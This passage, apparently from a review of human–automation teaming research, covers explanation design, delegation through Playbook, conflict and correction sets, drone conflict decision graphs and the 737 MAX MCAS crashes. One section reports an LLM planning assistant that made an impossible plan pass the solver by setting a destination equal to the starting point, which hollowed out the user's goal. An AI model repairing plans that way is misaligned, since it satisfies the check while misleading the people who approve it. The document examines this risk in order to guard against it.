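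Chen and colleagues suggest that people trusted the full list because it seemed to contain more information, even though the moves left out of the shorter version made no difference to the route. The shorter version may still be better for an operator under time pressure. The ratings don't show whether it is, since nobody had to use the explanations to make a decision.

### When an explanation lowers confidence

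Winikoff also used an online survey to compare full explanations, contrastive explanations and no explanation, with a separate group for each. Of the 161 people who answered, 104 remained after he excluded those who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. They read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three situations.

Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. For the robot, median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none.

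Winikoff suspects that explanations can reduce trust when they are too long or complex. The experiment can't confirm this, because the full and contrastive explanations differed in content as well as length. He also cites Kaptein and colleagues' earlier study of a health application for children with diabetes, in which explanations made users less likely to follow the system's recommendations.

One of the two situations shows how a contrastive explanation can fail. The drone has agreed to guide a rescuer, but its battery is low, so it flies towards a charging station. The full explanation includes the low battery. The contrastive explanation says only that the drone was not yet at the station, which explains why it flew there instead of charging immediately. Most people would probably ask why it left the rescuer, and the contrastive explanation leaves out the reason, which is the low battery.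 More participants preferred the full explanation in this situation. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative themselves. On a drone screen, an operator could select "guide the rescuer" from the drone's available tasks and ask why it isn't doing that.

### Adapt the explanation to the reader

Large language models make it easy to rewrite an explanation for different people. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) presents COMPASS, a program that decides how to rewrite it. In the main example, three robots and a worker share the tasks on a construction site. When someone asks about the plan, COMPASS chooses the level of detail (high or summary), the tone (formal or casual) and the format (paragraph, numbered list or bullet points). It puts these choices into instructions for a language model, along with the plan and the reader's profile.

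COMPASS can't observe directly how attentive a reader is or how much they understand. It therefore keeps a probability for each possible state and chooses the options with the highest expected value. The value of an option depends on how often readers with the same profile have accepted it:

`value = 5 + 15 · κ · r^0.88`

Here, r is the estimated acceptance rate, which is the number of acceptances plus 1, divided by the number of responses plus 2. The factor κ is 1 if the option fits the reader's state, 0.75 if it fits partly and 0.5 if it doesn't. The exponent makes an improvement to an unpopular option count for slightly more than the same improvement to a popular one.

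In one worked scenario, COMPASS first gives an AI expert a detailed technical paragraph. As other experts respond to paragraphs, total acceptances rise from 29 to 34 and rejections from 8 to 57. The estimated acceptance rate drops from 0.77 to 0.38, and the value of a paragraph that fits the reader drops from 16.9 to 11.3, so COMPASS switches to a step-by-step list. At the end of a long day, a separate program estimates that the expert's attention is low, and COMPASS switches to a short explanation in bullet points. Vázquez and colleagues assume that such a program is available and did not test one in this scenario.

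The study tested tailored explanations on 32 people: 15 AI experts, 13 non-experts and 4 specialists in finance or management. Participants rated the detail, tone and format of an explanation, stated their preferences, and rated a new version based on those preferences. This tested explanations revised in response to explicit requests, not the automatic loop. In the construction example, the AI experts raised 21 of their 45 ratings and lowered 10. The non-experts raised 16 of 39 and lowered 13, while the specialists raised 3 of 12 and lowered 7.

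People's judgments of the explanations also differed from the software's settings. Of the 19 participants given an explanation meant to be highly detailed, 12 called it a summary. In another test, five computer scientists guessed which type of reader each explanation was for. They were right 50% of the time for the construction site and 62% for a farming example, compared with 33% expected by chance.

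COMPASS shows that software can adjust an explanation continuously, but it learns from whether readers accept the explanation rather than whether they understand it. A reader may accept a short, friendly text that leaves out a serious risk. If a drone team used this method, the designers would need to make some content mandatory, such as the time left to respond and the evidence for a sighting, and let the software vary only the presentation.

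### Check that the explanation is true

Before testing whether people understand an explanation, developers need to test whether it describes the system correctly. The risk of an incorrect explanation is greatest when a separate program creates it by imitating the system. In *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, Yin, Lam and Watson (2026) feed many situations to a complicated controller, record its responses and fit IF-THEN rules to these pairs to approximate the controller. A language model then turns the rules into a report.

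Rules that closely match each of a controller's responses can still lead to different behaviour over time, because small errors accumulate. Yin and colleagues therefore run the rules and the original controller from the same starting point, and use the difference between the results to improve the rules. For example, a developer could let the rules fly a drone through a simulated search in fog. If the simulated drone drifts from the real one's path, the explanation is incomplete. Yin and colleagues evaluated the reports with simulated users, so their results don't show how well people understand the reports.

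### Four ways to check understanding

**Asking people to predict the next action tests their understanding.** A trainer can show an operator a recording of a search, pause it as the fog thickens and ask what the drone will do. The recordings should include cases that the explanation didn't mention, such as fog with a low battery, because an operator can repeat "fog means lower and slower" without understanding the rule. The outcomes should also be balanced, because if the drone descends in 80% of the recordings, an operator who always answers "descend" will score 80%. Testing a second group that hasn't seen the explanation shows how well people can predict without it.

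**Question people in mid-task.** Agrawal and Cleland-Huang use the engineer Mica Endsley's description of situational awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. Each level suggests a question. During a simulated mission, the trainer can pause the simulation at an unexpected moment, hide the screens and ask:

- Which drones are flying below 25 metres?
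- Why did Blue descend?
- Where will Blue be in two minutes?

An operator who answers only the first question correctly is reading the display but not using the explanations. Trainers can't pause a real mission, and even a question over the radio adds to the operator's work, so this method is mainly suited to training.

**User studies should measure the results of the task.** According to Beyer and colleagues, participants in user studies typically complete a task with and without explanations, and researchers compare their speed or number of clicks. Half of the participants should start with the explanations, because people improve with practice. For drone operators, clicks matter less than the time they take to find the victim, the drone errors they miss, and the correct actions they overrule. The simulation therefore has to include drone errors. Winikoff regards the systems in his survey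 as trustworthy, so the survey could show whether explanations increased justified trust, but not whether they helped people catch a mistake.

**Compare trust with actual reliability.** Suppose two operators each judge 40 possible sightings, of which 30 are people and 10 are logs or reflections. Afterwards, both rate their trust in the drone 4 out of 5.

| | Operator 1 | Operator 2 |
|---|---|---|
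| Real sightings accepted | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| False sightings accepted | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Correct decisions | 30 of 40 (75%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Trust rating | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Operator 1 accepts everything, so the explanations make no difference to these decisions. Operator 2 makes better decisions overall but rejects sightings of two real people, which may be the more serious problem in a rescue. Neither problem shows up in the trust ratings. Trainers should also compare how often operators accept sightings in different conditions. If the drone's sightings are correct 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% in glare, an operator who accepts nearly all of them in both conditions hasn't learned when to doubt the drone.

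Satisfaction ratings are easier to collect than any of these measures, but they don't show what people understood. In both situations where Winikoff's full explanations reduced confidence in the system, participants preferred them to the contrastive ones. In the COMPASS study, the finance and management specialists mostly lowered their ratings of the new explanation in the construction example, yet almost all gave it 4 or 5 out of 5 for helping them understand. That second rating is still only their opinion of their own understanding. High ratings can also accompany poor judgements by the system, as in the study of system logs. Ratings are useful for finding explanations that people won't read, but to find out what readers learned, a designer has to ask them questions that have right answers.

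### How far self-explaining systems have come

Beyer and colleagues searched four databases in April 2025 and selected 105 studies from 507 results. They define self-explainability as a system's ability to generate and deliver explanations of its behaviour while it runs. An explanation has to include the important circumstances, at least one reason and the steps of the behaviour. Listing the sensor readings that most influenced a decision doesn't qualify, because the reader still has to work out how the readings led to the decision. Beyer and colleagues found that only 24 of the studies met the definition, and they placed those 24 on a six-level scale.

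| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | It provides no explanation. |
| 1 | An explanation is available while the system runs, but the system doesn't offer it unprompted. |
| 2 | It recognises behaviour that needs explaining and explains it unprompted. |
| 3 | It also tailors explanations to different groups, such as users and developers. |
| 4 | It also improves its explanations or elaborates on them when people ask. |
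| 5 | It can explain all its past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to every relevant group. |

Researchers had built no system above level 2. Higher levels appeared only in proposals, some with partial prototypes. Beyer and colleagues rate the vision behind MAB-EX at level 4, but its implementation is far below that.

From level 2 up, the scale requires a system to explain itself without being asked. Drone Response is not among the 24 systems, but its templates seem to fit level 2, because a drone sends an event, an action and a reason unprompted. COMPASS appeared after the search. It tailors and revises its explanations, which are abilities from levels 3 and 4, but it waits for a request. Because each level includes the abilities of those below it, COMPASS would probably count as level 1. Designers should therefore read the levels as a description of abilities, not as a ranking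 of usefulness. An engineer studying a plan at a desk may get more help from a level 1 system that answers questions well than from a level 2 system that interrupts.

The review also found no accepted standard for evaluating explanations. Researchers choose measures to suit their own systems, and many prefer scores that a computer can calculate, because studies with people are slow and expensive. Evaluation was the most common topic for future work, named in 22 of the 105 studies. None of the self-explaining systems had been tested for robustness, which would show whether small changes in a situation produce large changes in the explanation. A drone would fail such a test if it gave fog as the reason in one message and glare in the next while its camera image barely changed, even if operators found both messages clear.

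## Agree on a plan

People often receive an explanation only after the system has acted. They have more influence if they agree with the system beforehand on what it will do, and they can then judge its actions against that plan. The plan rarely needs to cover everything. An operator who knows the river may want to set the order in which it is searched and let the drones choose their altitudes. Another operator, with two radio calls waiting, may want to specify only which stretch of river to search.

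### Delegate at any level

Playbook, the delegation system that Miller developed with the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and others, takes its name from team sports. A captain calls a play by a short name, and every player knows the play's purpose and their own part in it but still chooses exactly where to run.

*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) defines delegation as giving a subordinate a task, some resources, and some authority to decide how to use them to perform the task. A supervisor who hands over no authority still makes every decision and saves no work. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* lists five kinds of instruction that a supervisor can combine, each of which gives the subordinate a different duty.

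| What the person gives | Example from a river search | What the system owes in return |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Photograph the whole stretch before dark | Reach the goal by any available means, or report that it can't |
| A plan | Fly up the east bank and down the west bank | Follow the plan whatever the result, or report that it can't |
| A limit | Do not fly over the campsite | Avoid this, or report that it can't |
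| A stipulation | Include the bridge where the witness stood | Include this, or report that it can't |
| A preference | Searching deep water early matters more than saving battery power | Choose the options that score best |

A person can easily give a plan while thinking of it as a goal. Suppose the drone is told to fly up one bank and down the other, and wind blurs half of its pictures. If that instruction is a plan, the drone is finished when it lands, but if the goal is to photograph the stretch, it has to fly again. A screen that labels each instruction as a goal or a plan would show the operator which one the drone is following.

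*A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) describes in detail the task model that Playbook uses as its shared representation. The model is a tree with the whole mission at the top and smaller tasks below. It shows which tasks are necessary, which are optional, which are alternatives to one another, and which must come first. In the paper's example of a ground attack by unmanned aircraft, the aircraft must fly in, attack and fly out, and may also suppress the enemy's defences. A plan that includes suppression must use one of three known methods.

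The task model contains the system's tasks, not the operator's, because the operator uses it to give orders. Its two lower limits are the smallest task a person would want to command, such as "fly to this point", and the smallest task the planning software has to work out, such as a flap setting. The second usually lies deeper in the tree.

To turn the general tree into a plan for today's mission, a person chooses between alternatives and fills in values such as a destination. The planning software decides whatever they leave open, before or during the mission. Only the record of a finished mission contains every detail, and Miller and colleagues warn against filling in too much in advance. A commander could order a flap setting of 3.17 degrees at a precise hundredth of a second, but the right setting only becomes clear a fraction of a second before the aircraft needs it.

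### One search, from play to plan

Playbook's developers designed it for military vehicles, but a river search has the same structure. Suppose a rescue team has three drones and a library of plays that includes "river search". The operator and the planning software share a definition of this play, in which the drones launch, fly to the area, search it with daylight or thermal cameras, check any sightings and return.

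1. The operator selects "river search". The software asks for the values it cannot choose itself, which are the stretch of river and the landing place.
2. The operator marks 6 kilometres of river on the map and a landing place beside the road.
3. Because of fog, the operator opens the "search" branch and chooses thermal cameras. Only two of the drones carry one, so the software greys out the third.
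4. The operator adds a limit, that no drone may fly over the campsite, and leaves the altitudes and the order of the search open.
5. The operator selects "finish plan", and the software tries to work out the rest.

In this case it fails. The drones need four passes to cover the width of the river, which makes 24 kilometres of flying. At 5 metres per second, this takes 80 minutes. After travel and a reserve, each battery leaves 20 minutes for searching, so the two drones can search for 40 minutes between them and cover 3 of the 6 kilometres. The software reports the shortfall and its cause. The operator allows each drone one change of battery, which doubles the searching time to 80 minutes. The software then draws the finished routes on the map for approval.

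The prototype that Miller and colleagues describe checks after every choice whether the plan is feasible, so the operator would have learned of the problem at step 3. It plans attacks on airfields and similar missions. For an airfield, the user has to provide a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, and five selections can be enough to produce a workable plan for several aircraft.

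The same tree can serve people with different jobs and different amounts of time. A commander with many drones can stay near the top, while an operator planning a difficult flight can go down to individual waypoints. During a mission, an operator can call a small play such as "look at this spot" and let the drone choose its path and speed. A short command is faster to give but allows less control over the result.

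The agreement also has to specify how much the system may do without asking, which can vary by task. In Miller's scheme, it can also vary by resource, so the planner might use the team's own drones freely but have to ask before borrowing one from the fire service.

Playbook was less complete than this example suggests. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller describes prototypes that accepted plans and stipulations, but not yet goals or limits. A separate system handled preferences by dividing scarce radio capacity among military units according to their commanders' priorities. Miller called all of this a proof of concept, and warned that delegating to a badly prepared subordinate can cause more work than it saves.

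### The part of the agreement that nobody states

Whoever receives an instruction has to use common ground to fill in what it leaves out. In *Trust and Delegation*, Miller (2014) describes a football captain who calls for a long pass. The captain doesn't need to tell the players not to shoot their opponents, because everyone on the field shares the rules of the game and of society. Miller calls these shared rules a "backplane".

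Machines have a much smaller backplane, which engineers have usually built in as safety behaviour. A drone may return to a set point when it loses its radio signal, or raise an alert when its fuel drops to the amount it needs to get home. Miller recommends connecting these rules to the planning stage, so that the system warns the pilot before starting a play that would use up the fuel reserve, as a human subordinate would without being asked.

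Background rules can also cause trouble when the operator and the system have different ones in mind. Suppose the rescue team's drones return to their launch point whenever they lose contact, and an hour into the search a rescue helicopter lands there. The rule was harmless when the operator approved the plan, and nobody has changed it since. The approval screen could list the automatic behaviours that might take effect during the mission, with the place or value each one uses. The operator could then see that the launch point is still part of the plan after every drone has left it.

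### What happened when people used plays

The first systematic tests used RoboFlag, a simulated game in which two teams of robots try to capture each other's flag. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments in which participants supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Using a simple form of Playbook, participants could call plays, steer robots by setting waypoints, or do both.

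In the first experiment, the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence. Participants with the delegation interface won more often and finished sooner. In the second, participants did better when they could use both plays and manual control, but they reported a slightly higher workload. The third compared eight interfaces, which differed in how abstract a command could be and in whether a play could go to one robot or to several. The flexible interfaces worked better than the restricted ones with four robots, but not with eight.

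One plausible reason for this limit is that choosing how to give a command also takes attention. With eight robots, participants may not have had time to use the choices that helped them with four. For a drone team, this suggests that the full tree is most useful before launch and that a busy operator needs a few well-chosen plays during the mission.

*Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018) compared plays with other forms of help in a simulator. Six pairs of participants shared a pool of up to five drones while watching two neighbouring areas. They dealt with high-value targets, tracked military vehicles, marked civilian ones and answered chat messages, in that order of priority. Each pair worked in three conditions: entirely by hand, with tools for managing the cameras, and with plays that controlled both flight and cameras. One of the camera tools pointed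 two drones' cameras at the same point.

The pairs were more accurate with plays, and their combined score, which weighted important tasks more heavily, was also highest with plays. These results are encouraging, but the sample was small and unusual. All twelve participants were men aged 19 to 25 who played video games for at least ten hours a week, and none had experience as a pilot or drone operator. They may have adapted to a new interface faster than most rescue workers would.

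Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa asked twenty professional pilots to evaluate a similar interface, a Playbook for airliners with a single pilot, who shares the work with an autonomous team-mate and can call and modify plays. The pilots preferred the Playbook interface for working with the team-mate, and stressed in interviews that human-like communication was critical for making decisions. Their preference makes it more likely that pilots would accept such a system, but only a comparison of their flying could show whether it makes them safer.

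Developers have also moved some choices from the operator to software. In IMPACT, a system that lets one person control air, ground and sea vehicles, an operator can call a play to watch a building. A software agent then recommends a vehicle based on travel time, fuel use and other factors, as *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (2022) describes. The operator has less to specify, but should still be able to choose a different vehicle.

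Some users want to keep control even when giving it up would be faster. *Playbook for UAS*, a set of NASA slides about a planning interface for drones, recommends letting users control waypoints and make decisions in real time. One user commented, "Pilots don't like being told what to do", and another asked for notifications at critical points. The task model allows for both, because a person can leave a branch to the software and still open it later.

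### When the goals don't fit together

The operator in the river search could solve the battery problem with one extra permission. But often no plan can meet all of people's goals, and they need to know which goals clash and what they could give up. Automated planning has two exact concepts for this. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) use them in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* to let people explore the possible plans by asking questions.

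A conflict set (technically a "minimal unsolvable subset") is a group of goals that no plan can achieve together, although a plan could achieve the rest if the person dropped any one of them. A correction set (a "minimal correction set") is a group of goals whose removal makes all the remaining goals achievable together, where removing only some of the group would not be enough.

Fouilhé and colleagues illustrate the concepts with a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Cooking and the match both take up the evening. To find the conflict sets, a planner checks which combinations have a plan:

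| Goals | Does a plan exist? |
|---|---|
| Shopping and cooking | Yes |
| Shopping and match | Yes |
| Cooking and match | No |
| Shopping, cooking and match | No |

Cooking and the match can't both happen, but either can happen alone, so {cooking, match} is a conflict set. All three goals together are also impossible, but they don't form a conflict set, because shopping isn't part of the problem and dropping it leaves the other two still in conflict.

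The correction sets are {cooking} and {match}. Removing either one leaves two goals that can both be met. Removing both would also work but would give up more than necessary. Removing only shopping would not resolve the conflict.

The correction sets show the parent what would work but not which choice is better. Suppose the match is worth 3 points to the parent, cooking 2 and shopping 1. Giving up cooking leaves 3 + 1 = 4 points, and giving up the match leaves 2 + 1 = 3. The better choice is therefore to keep the match and shopping.

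With a single conflict, the answer is obvious. With several, the two kinds of set give different information. Suppose a rescue commander with three drones wants to search the whole river before dark, take sharp pictures and keep one drone in reserve. The planner finds two conflict sets:

- {whole river, sharp pictures}, because sharp pictures require low, slow flights, and even three drones would run out of daylight
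- {whole river, reserve drone}, because two drones can't cover the river in time, even with coarser pictures

A correction set must include at least one goal from every conflict set and no goal it could do without. Here the correction sets are {whole river} and {sharp pictures, reserve drone}. The commander can either search a shorter stretch, or accept coarser pictures and send out the reserve drone. A commander who hears only about the first conflict might give up the sharp pictures and find that the search is still impossible.

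The number of conflict sets and correction sets can grow exponentially with the number of goals. The main task in Fouilhé and colleagues' experiment had 19 goals, which produced 224 conflict sets and 313 correction sets. That is too many to read through, so people need a way to ask about the ones that matter to them.

### Ask the planner in ordinary language

Fouilhé and colleagues let people work towards a plan in rounds. In each round, a person selects the goals that the plan must meet, and a planner looks for one that meets them. The person can then ask questions before selecting goals for the next round. The researchers collected the types of question in an interview with future users at a manufacturing company. If no plan exists, people can ask why, or how to make one possible. If a plan exists but leaves out some goals, they can ask the four questions below. The answers assume the current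 plan for the river has sharp pictures and a reserve drone but covers only part of it.

| Question | Where the answer comes from | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why aren't we searching the whole river? | Conflict sets | That would conflict with sharp pictures, and also with keeping a reserve drone |
| What if we insist on the whole river? | Conflict sets | You would lose the sharp pictures and the reserve drone |
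| Can we add the whole river to this plan? | Conflict sets | No |
| How could we search the whole river? | Correction sets | Give up both the sharp pictures and the reserve drone |

The first three questions use the same calculation and differ only in the wording of the answer. The researchers assumed that a person asking the "can" question doesn't want to lose anything already in the plan, because the human planners they asked had never considered giving up a goal in reply to such a question. In a rescue, however, a bare "no" could end a discussion too early, so the system should add what the commander would have to give up.

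The planner can answer only questions in a formal notation, so a language model translates in both directions. For example, the parent, whose current plan includes the match, might ask, "How can I find time to cook dinner?"

1. The language model identifies this as a "how" question about the goal "cooking".
2. The interface shows how it has understood the question, so that the parent can correct it.
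3. The planning software looks for correction sets that do not include cooking, and finds {match}.
4. The language model turns this into a sentence, such as "You'd need to cancel the sports match."

Another instance of the model suggests questions after each round, because people in a pilot study had struggled to think of any. A further instance translates new goals into temporal logic, so a person can add "never take the children shopping".

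Fouilhé and colleagues left the planning to separate software partly because they doubted that language models could do it reliably. That is no longer a good reason, because Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp published *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* in November 2025 and models have improved a great deal since. A stronger reason to use a planner is that conflict sets are claims about what is impossible. To show that no plan includes both cooking and the match, a program has to rule out every possible plan, and a planner can do this with a procedure that other people can repeat and check. If a language model looks for a plan and doesn't find one, a plan may still exist. A capable model could write and run the exhaustive search itself, but the answer should still come from the search.

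The division of work also leaves people to set their own priorities. The planner and the language models had information about which goals were compatible, but not about how much each was worth. If people agreed on weights for the goals, software could calculate the best combination itself, so conversation is most useful while people's priorities are still unsettled.

### Did conversation lead to better plans?

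Fouilhé and colleagues tested their system on 131 people recruited online. In one group, 66 people could ask questions freely or choose suggested ones, and a language model answered. The other 65 chose from a fixed list of question types and received template answers. Both groups had access to the same conflict and correction sets. An earlier study had already found that such explanations were better than none, so this study had no third group without them.

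After a short practice task, participants had 15 minutes to plan a day for a parent and two children, choosing from 19 activities worth between 1 and 3 points each. Their bonus rose with their score. The activities were worth 37 points in total, but the best possible plan scored 27. That plan left out the parent's drink with friends, even though it had the highest point value.

| | Free conversation | Templates |
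|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 65 |
| Average score (maximum 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Participants with the best possible plan | 10 | 9 |
| Average time taken | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The small difference in scores was not statistically significant. The conversation group asked half as many questions but did not necessarily need half as much information, because the language model could turn one question into several queries to the planner. It made 41.7 queries per participant on average. For example, "Can I add any other goals?" requires a separate check for each goal that is still missing. Free conversation therefore saved people from asking for each piece of information separately.

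The conversation group rated the explanations significantly better at helping them improve their plans and making the task easier. People in that group who asked more questions also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.33, while the template group showed no such relationship. This is weak evidence that asking questions helped, because participants who made more effort may have both asked more and planned better. The analysis excluded participants who never used the explanations.

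People in the conversation group took 61.7% of their questions from the suggestions. About half of the conversations ended after one question and one answer. An operator under pressure might stop there too, so the first answer should include anything that would change the decision.

The researchers checked 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found that the language model had identified the type and goals correctly in 91. In most of the errors, the model misrouted the question. It sometimes asked for a clarification it didn't need, and sometimes treated a new question as a follow-up and answered without consulting the planner. The second mistake is more dangerous because the answer may sound as certain as a calculated one.

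Two other parts of the translation remain untested. The researchers switched off the translation of new goals during the study so that everyone worked on the same task. They also didn't measure whether the language model's summaries matched the planner's results. A summary that mentions the sharp pictures but omits the reserve drone would be easy to read but would lead the commander to a plan that fails. The interface could guard against this by showing the planner's correction set beside the summary.

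The experiment tested members of the public on one planning task. Fouilhé and colleagues expect that specialists would ask harder questions and benefit more from conversation, which is plausible but untested. For now, the results suggest that free conversation is a more pleasant way to reach the same information, and that templates take fewer resources and lead to plans of about the same quality.

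### When the system proposes to change its own description

In the family example, the planner's description of the world was correct, and the parent only had to choose between goals. In a factory or a rescue, the description may be out of date. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff, 2026) presents an assistant that proposes changes to its own model and waits for a person to approve them.

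The assistant plans work for a modular production system in their laboratory. Its model lists what each machine can do and within what limits. A solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and numerical constraints, uses the model to look for a plan. If there is none, the solver returns a small group of constraints that clash, much like a conflict set. Language models interpret the user's request, explain the result and propose a repair. The assistant stops for the user's approval at three points:

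- before it starts planning, to confirm the goal
- when no plan exists, before it changes the model to make one possible
- when the user reports a fault, before it changes the model to reflect it

In one test, the user reported that the conveyor was defective. The assistant found the conveyor's entry in the model and removed it after approval, and the solver then found a plan that used other equipment. In another, the user's request required a depth of 2 millimetres, but the drilling module could only work between 5 and 10. The request also named a station that didn't match the one in the model. The assistant proposed changing the depth to 5 millimetres and correcting the station number.

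Vieira da Silva and colleagues evaluated 23 cases, repeating all except the ten simple questions about the machines five times.

| Type of case | Cases | Fully successful |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about what the machines can do | 10 | 9 |
| Requests with a possible plan | 4 | 4 |
| Impossible requests that the assistant had to explain | 4 | 3 |
| Impossible requests that it had to repair | 5 | 5 |

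A repair counted as successful if the assistant applied the change and the solver then found a plan, so the perfect result for repairs does not show that the plans still did what the user wanted. In two of five runs of the case with two clashes, the assistant proposed the wrong station. It set the transport's destination to its starting point, station 3, although the conveyor could have taken the product to station 7. The solver accepted this and left the transport out of its plan because the product was already at station 3.

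A drone team could run into the same problem. If the drones can't reach the far end of a search area, software could make the plan feasible by moving the end of the area to the launch point. That search would satisfy every constraint but find nobody. A commander who saw only "End point changed to P1. Approve?" might well agree. The commander would be much less likely to agree if the request also showed how the plan would change, such as the length of river searched falling from 6 kilometres to 0.

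The approval request should also show whether the assistant is correcting a fact or changing the product. If it removes a broken conveyor from its model, anyone who can see the conveyor can confirm the correction. If it changes the depth of a hole from 2 millimetres to 5, the person at the machine may have no right to agree to that. Because the same button would approve both, a safer design would send the first change to whoever can check the fact and the second to whoever set the goal.

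## Settle who decides when the two sides disagree

A request for approval works when the system can wait for the answer. In flight, a machine may act on its sensor readings while a person acts on what they see, and each can undo what the other has done. Cleland-Huang and colleagues call this a tug-of-war and warn that the machine often wins because it acts faster. In one of their examples, a drone flies low over a river to photograph the bank. Sunlight reflected from the water disturbs its altitude readings, and a safety rule makes it land where it is. The operator can see the water and orders it to climb. When the autopilot takes over again, the readings jump and the drone starts another landing.

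### Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

In 2018 and 2019, two crashes involving this kind of struggle killed 346 people. The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which made the plane handle like older 737s when its nose was high. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. It relied on one sensor for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Pilots could move the stabilizer back with electric switches on the control wheel, but this also reset MCAS. If the sensor still showed a high angle, the program pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

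On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in just over five minutes, and each time the captain trimmed it back up. He then handed control to the first officer, who had been busy with a checklist, but did not tell him about the repeated trimming. The first officer trimmed too briefly to counter each activation, and the aircraft hit the sea about a minute later. All 189 people on board died, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which helped to analyse the flight recorders.

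During development, Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single activation, because they assumed that pilots would fully correct the trim each time. But small shortfalls add up. If the program takes away 2 units of trim and the pilot restores 1.5, the aircraft is 2 units out of trim after four rounds.

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 found a way to stop MCAS. According to the Ethiopian Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022), the left sensor showed an angle of 74.5 degrees soon after take-off on 10 March 2019, while the right one showed about 15. After MCAS activated a second time, the first officer suggested switching off the stabilizer's electric trim, and the captain agreed. MCAS activated a third time, but the stabilizer didn't move.

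The switches also disabled the pilots' electric trim, and the stabilizer was still pushing the nose down. The pilots pulled on the control column with an average force of 94 pounds, and the first officer tried to trim by hand but reported that it wasn't working. After about two and a half minutes, the crew turned the electric trim back on and briefly used it twice. Five seconds later, MCAS activated for the fourth time. The recordings end 23 seconds later, and all 157 people on board died.

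The Ethiopian investigators named the repeated nose-down commands as the probable cause, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2023) objected that they paid too little attention to human performance. The French investigation agency BEA (2023) agreed with the Ethiopian investigators about MCAS but wanted a fuller analysis of the crew's actions, especially before the first activation. These criticisms don't excuse the design. If a system depends on people to break a cycle, its designers need to test how people behave when several alarms sound at once. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault and took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and switch off the electric trim.

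The US Federal Aviation Administration cleared the way for the 737 MAX to return to service in November 2020. The revised MCAS can activate only once each time the sensed angle rises too high, and the angle must fall before it can activate again. Other self-adaptive systems can use the same rule and not repeat an action on the same evidence after a person overrules it. The Ethiopian crash suggests a second rule, that people should be able to take away the machine's authority without losing the controls they need.

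### A drone that wanted to go home

A struggle can also start when both sides have a sensible aim. Cleland-Huang and colleagues were manually flying one of their drones, which can fly like an aeroplane or hover on four rotors, when it unexpectedly reported a critically low battery. The pilot switched to hovering in order to land at once. The autopilot responded to the same warning by following its safety rule to return to the launch point, and climbed for the journey. The pilot switched back to hovering but now had to land from much higher up. The rotors failed on the way down, probably because of the battery, and the crash broke the drone's nose.

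The pilot and the autopilot agreed about the battery but disagreed about what to do, so better sensors would not have helped. Cleland-Huang and colleagues think the drone would probably have landed safely if the system had prevented the struggle. The autopilot needed a rule that a pilot's decision to land overrides the return home.

### The conflict decision graph

For Drone Response, Cleland-Huang and colleagues write such rules as a "conflict decision graph", a branching diagram that specifies when the drone acts, when it asks and how long it waits. One graph covers decisions based on camera images and another covers faults on board. The image graph uses each possible sighting's confidence and reliability scores, though the researchers call reliability "certainty" here.

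Suppose the designers set confidence thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6, a certainty threshold of 0.5 and a waiting time of 20 seconds. A drone then detects an object in the river with confidence 0.45 and certainty 0.3.

1. The software checks the confidence. The drone would ignore anything below 0.2, but 0.45 lies in the low-confidence range between the two thresholds.
2. It checks the certainty. At 0.5 or above, the drone would take no action, because the software finds the object unconvincing and has no special reason to doubt its own judgement. At 0.3, the drone asks the operator.
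3. If the operator confirms the sighting within 20 seconds, the system raises a "victim detected" alert and the drone starts to track the person.
4. If the operator rejects the sighting or doesn't reply, the drone takes no action.
5. The system stores the feedback and uses it in later decisions.

The waiting time starts at a default value and then changes with the operator's workload score. The thresholds depend on the task. Cleland-Huang and colleagues suggest low thresholds for detecting a drowning person, so that operators receive more alerts, and higher ones for routine object labelling.

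Lowering the first confidence threshold makes the drone ignore fewer objects, but lowering the certainty threshold can make it ignore more. If the certainty threshold were 0.2 in the example, a certainty of 0.3 would count as high, and the drone would drop the sighting without asking. Designers should therefore test each threshold separately on recorded missions and count the people the drone would have ignored.

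In step 4, an operator's silence has the same result as a rejection, while the team's other procedure for doubtful sightings returns responsibility to the drone. When the search is for a missing person, the worksheet's rule of alerting a second operator is safer than either.

Without stored feedback, a drone might report a floating log, receive a rejection, see the log from a new angle and report it again. Drone Response therefore combines the image score with the location of the sighting and recent feedback. After a rejection, the confidence for that sighting can fall below the lowest threshold, and the drone then stops reporting it, at least for a time.

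In a river, this memory could hide a victim, because the log drifts away and a person may drift into the same place. A rejection should therefore expire after a time that depends on the current, and the map should show where rejections are still suppressing reports.

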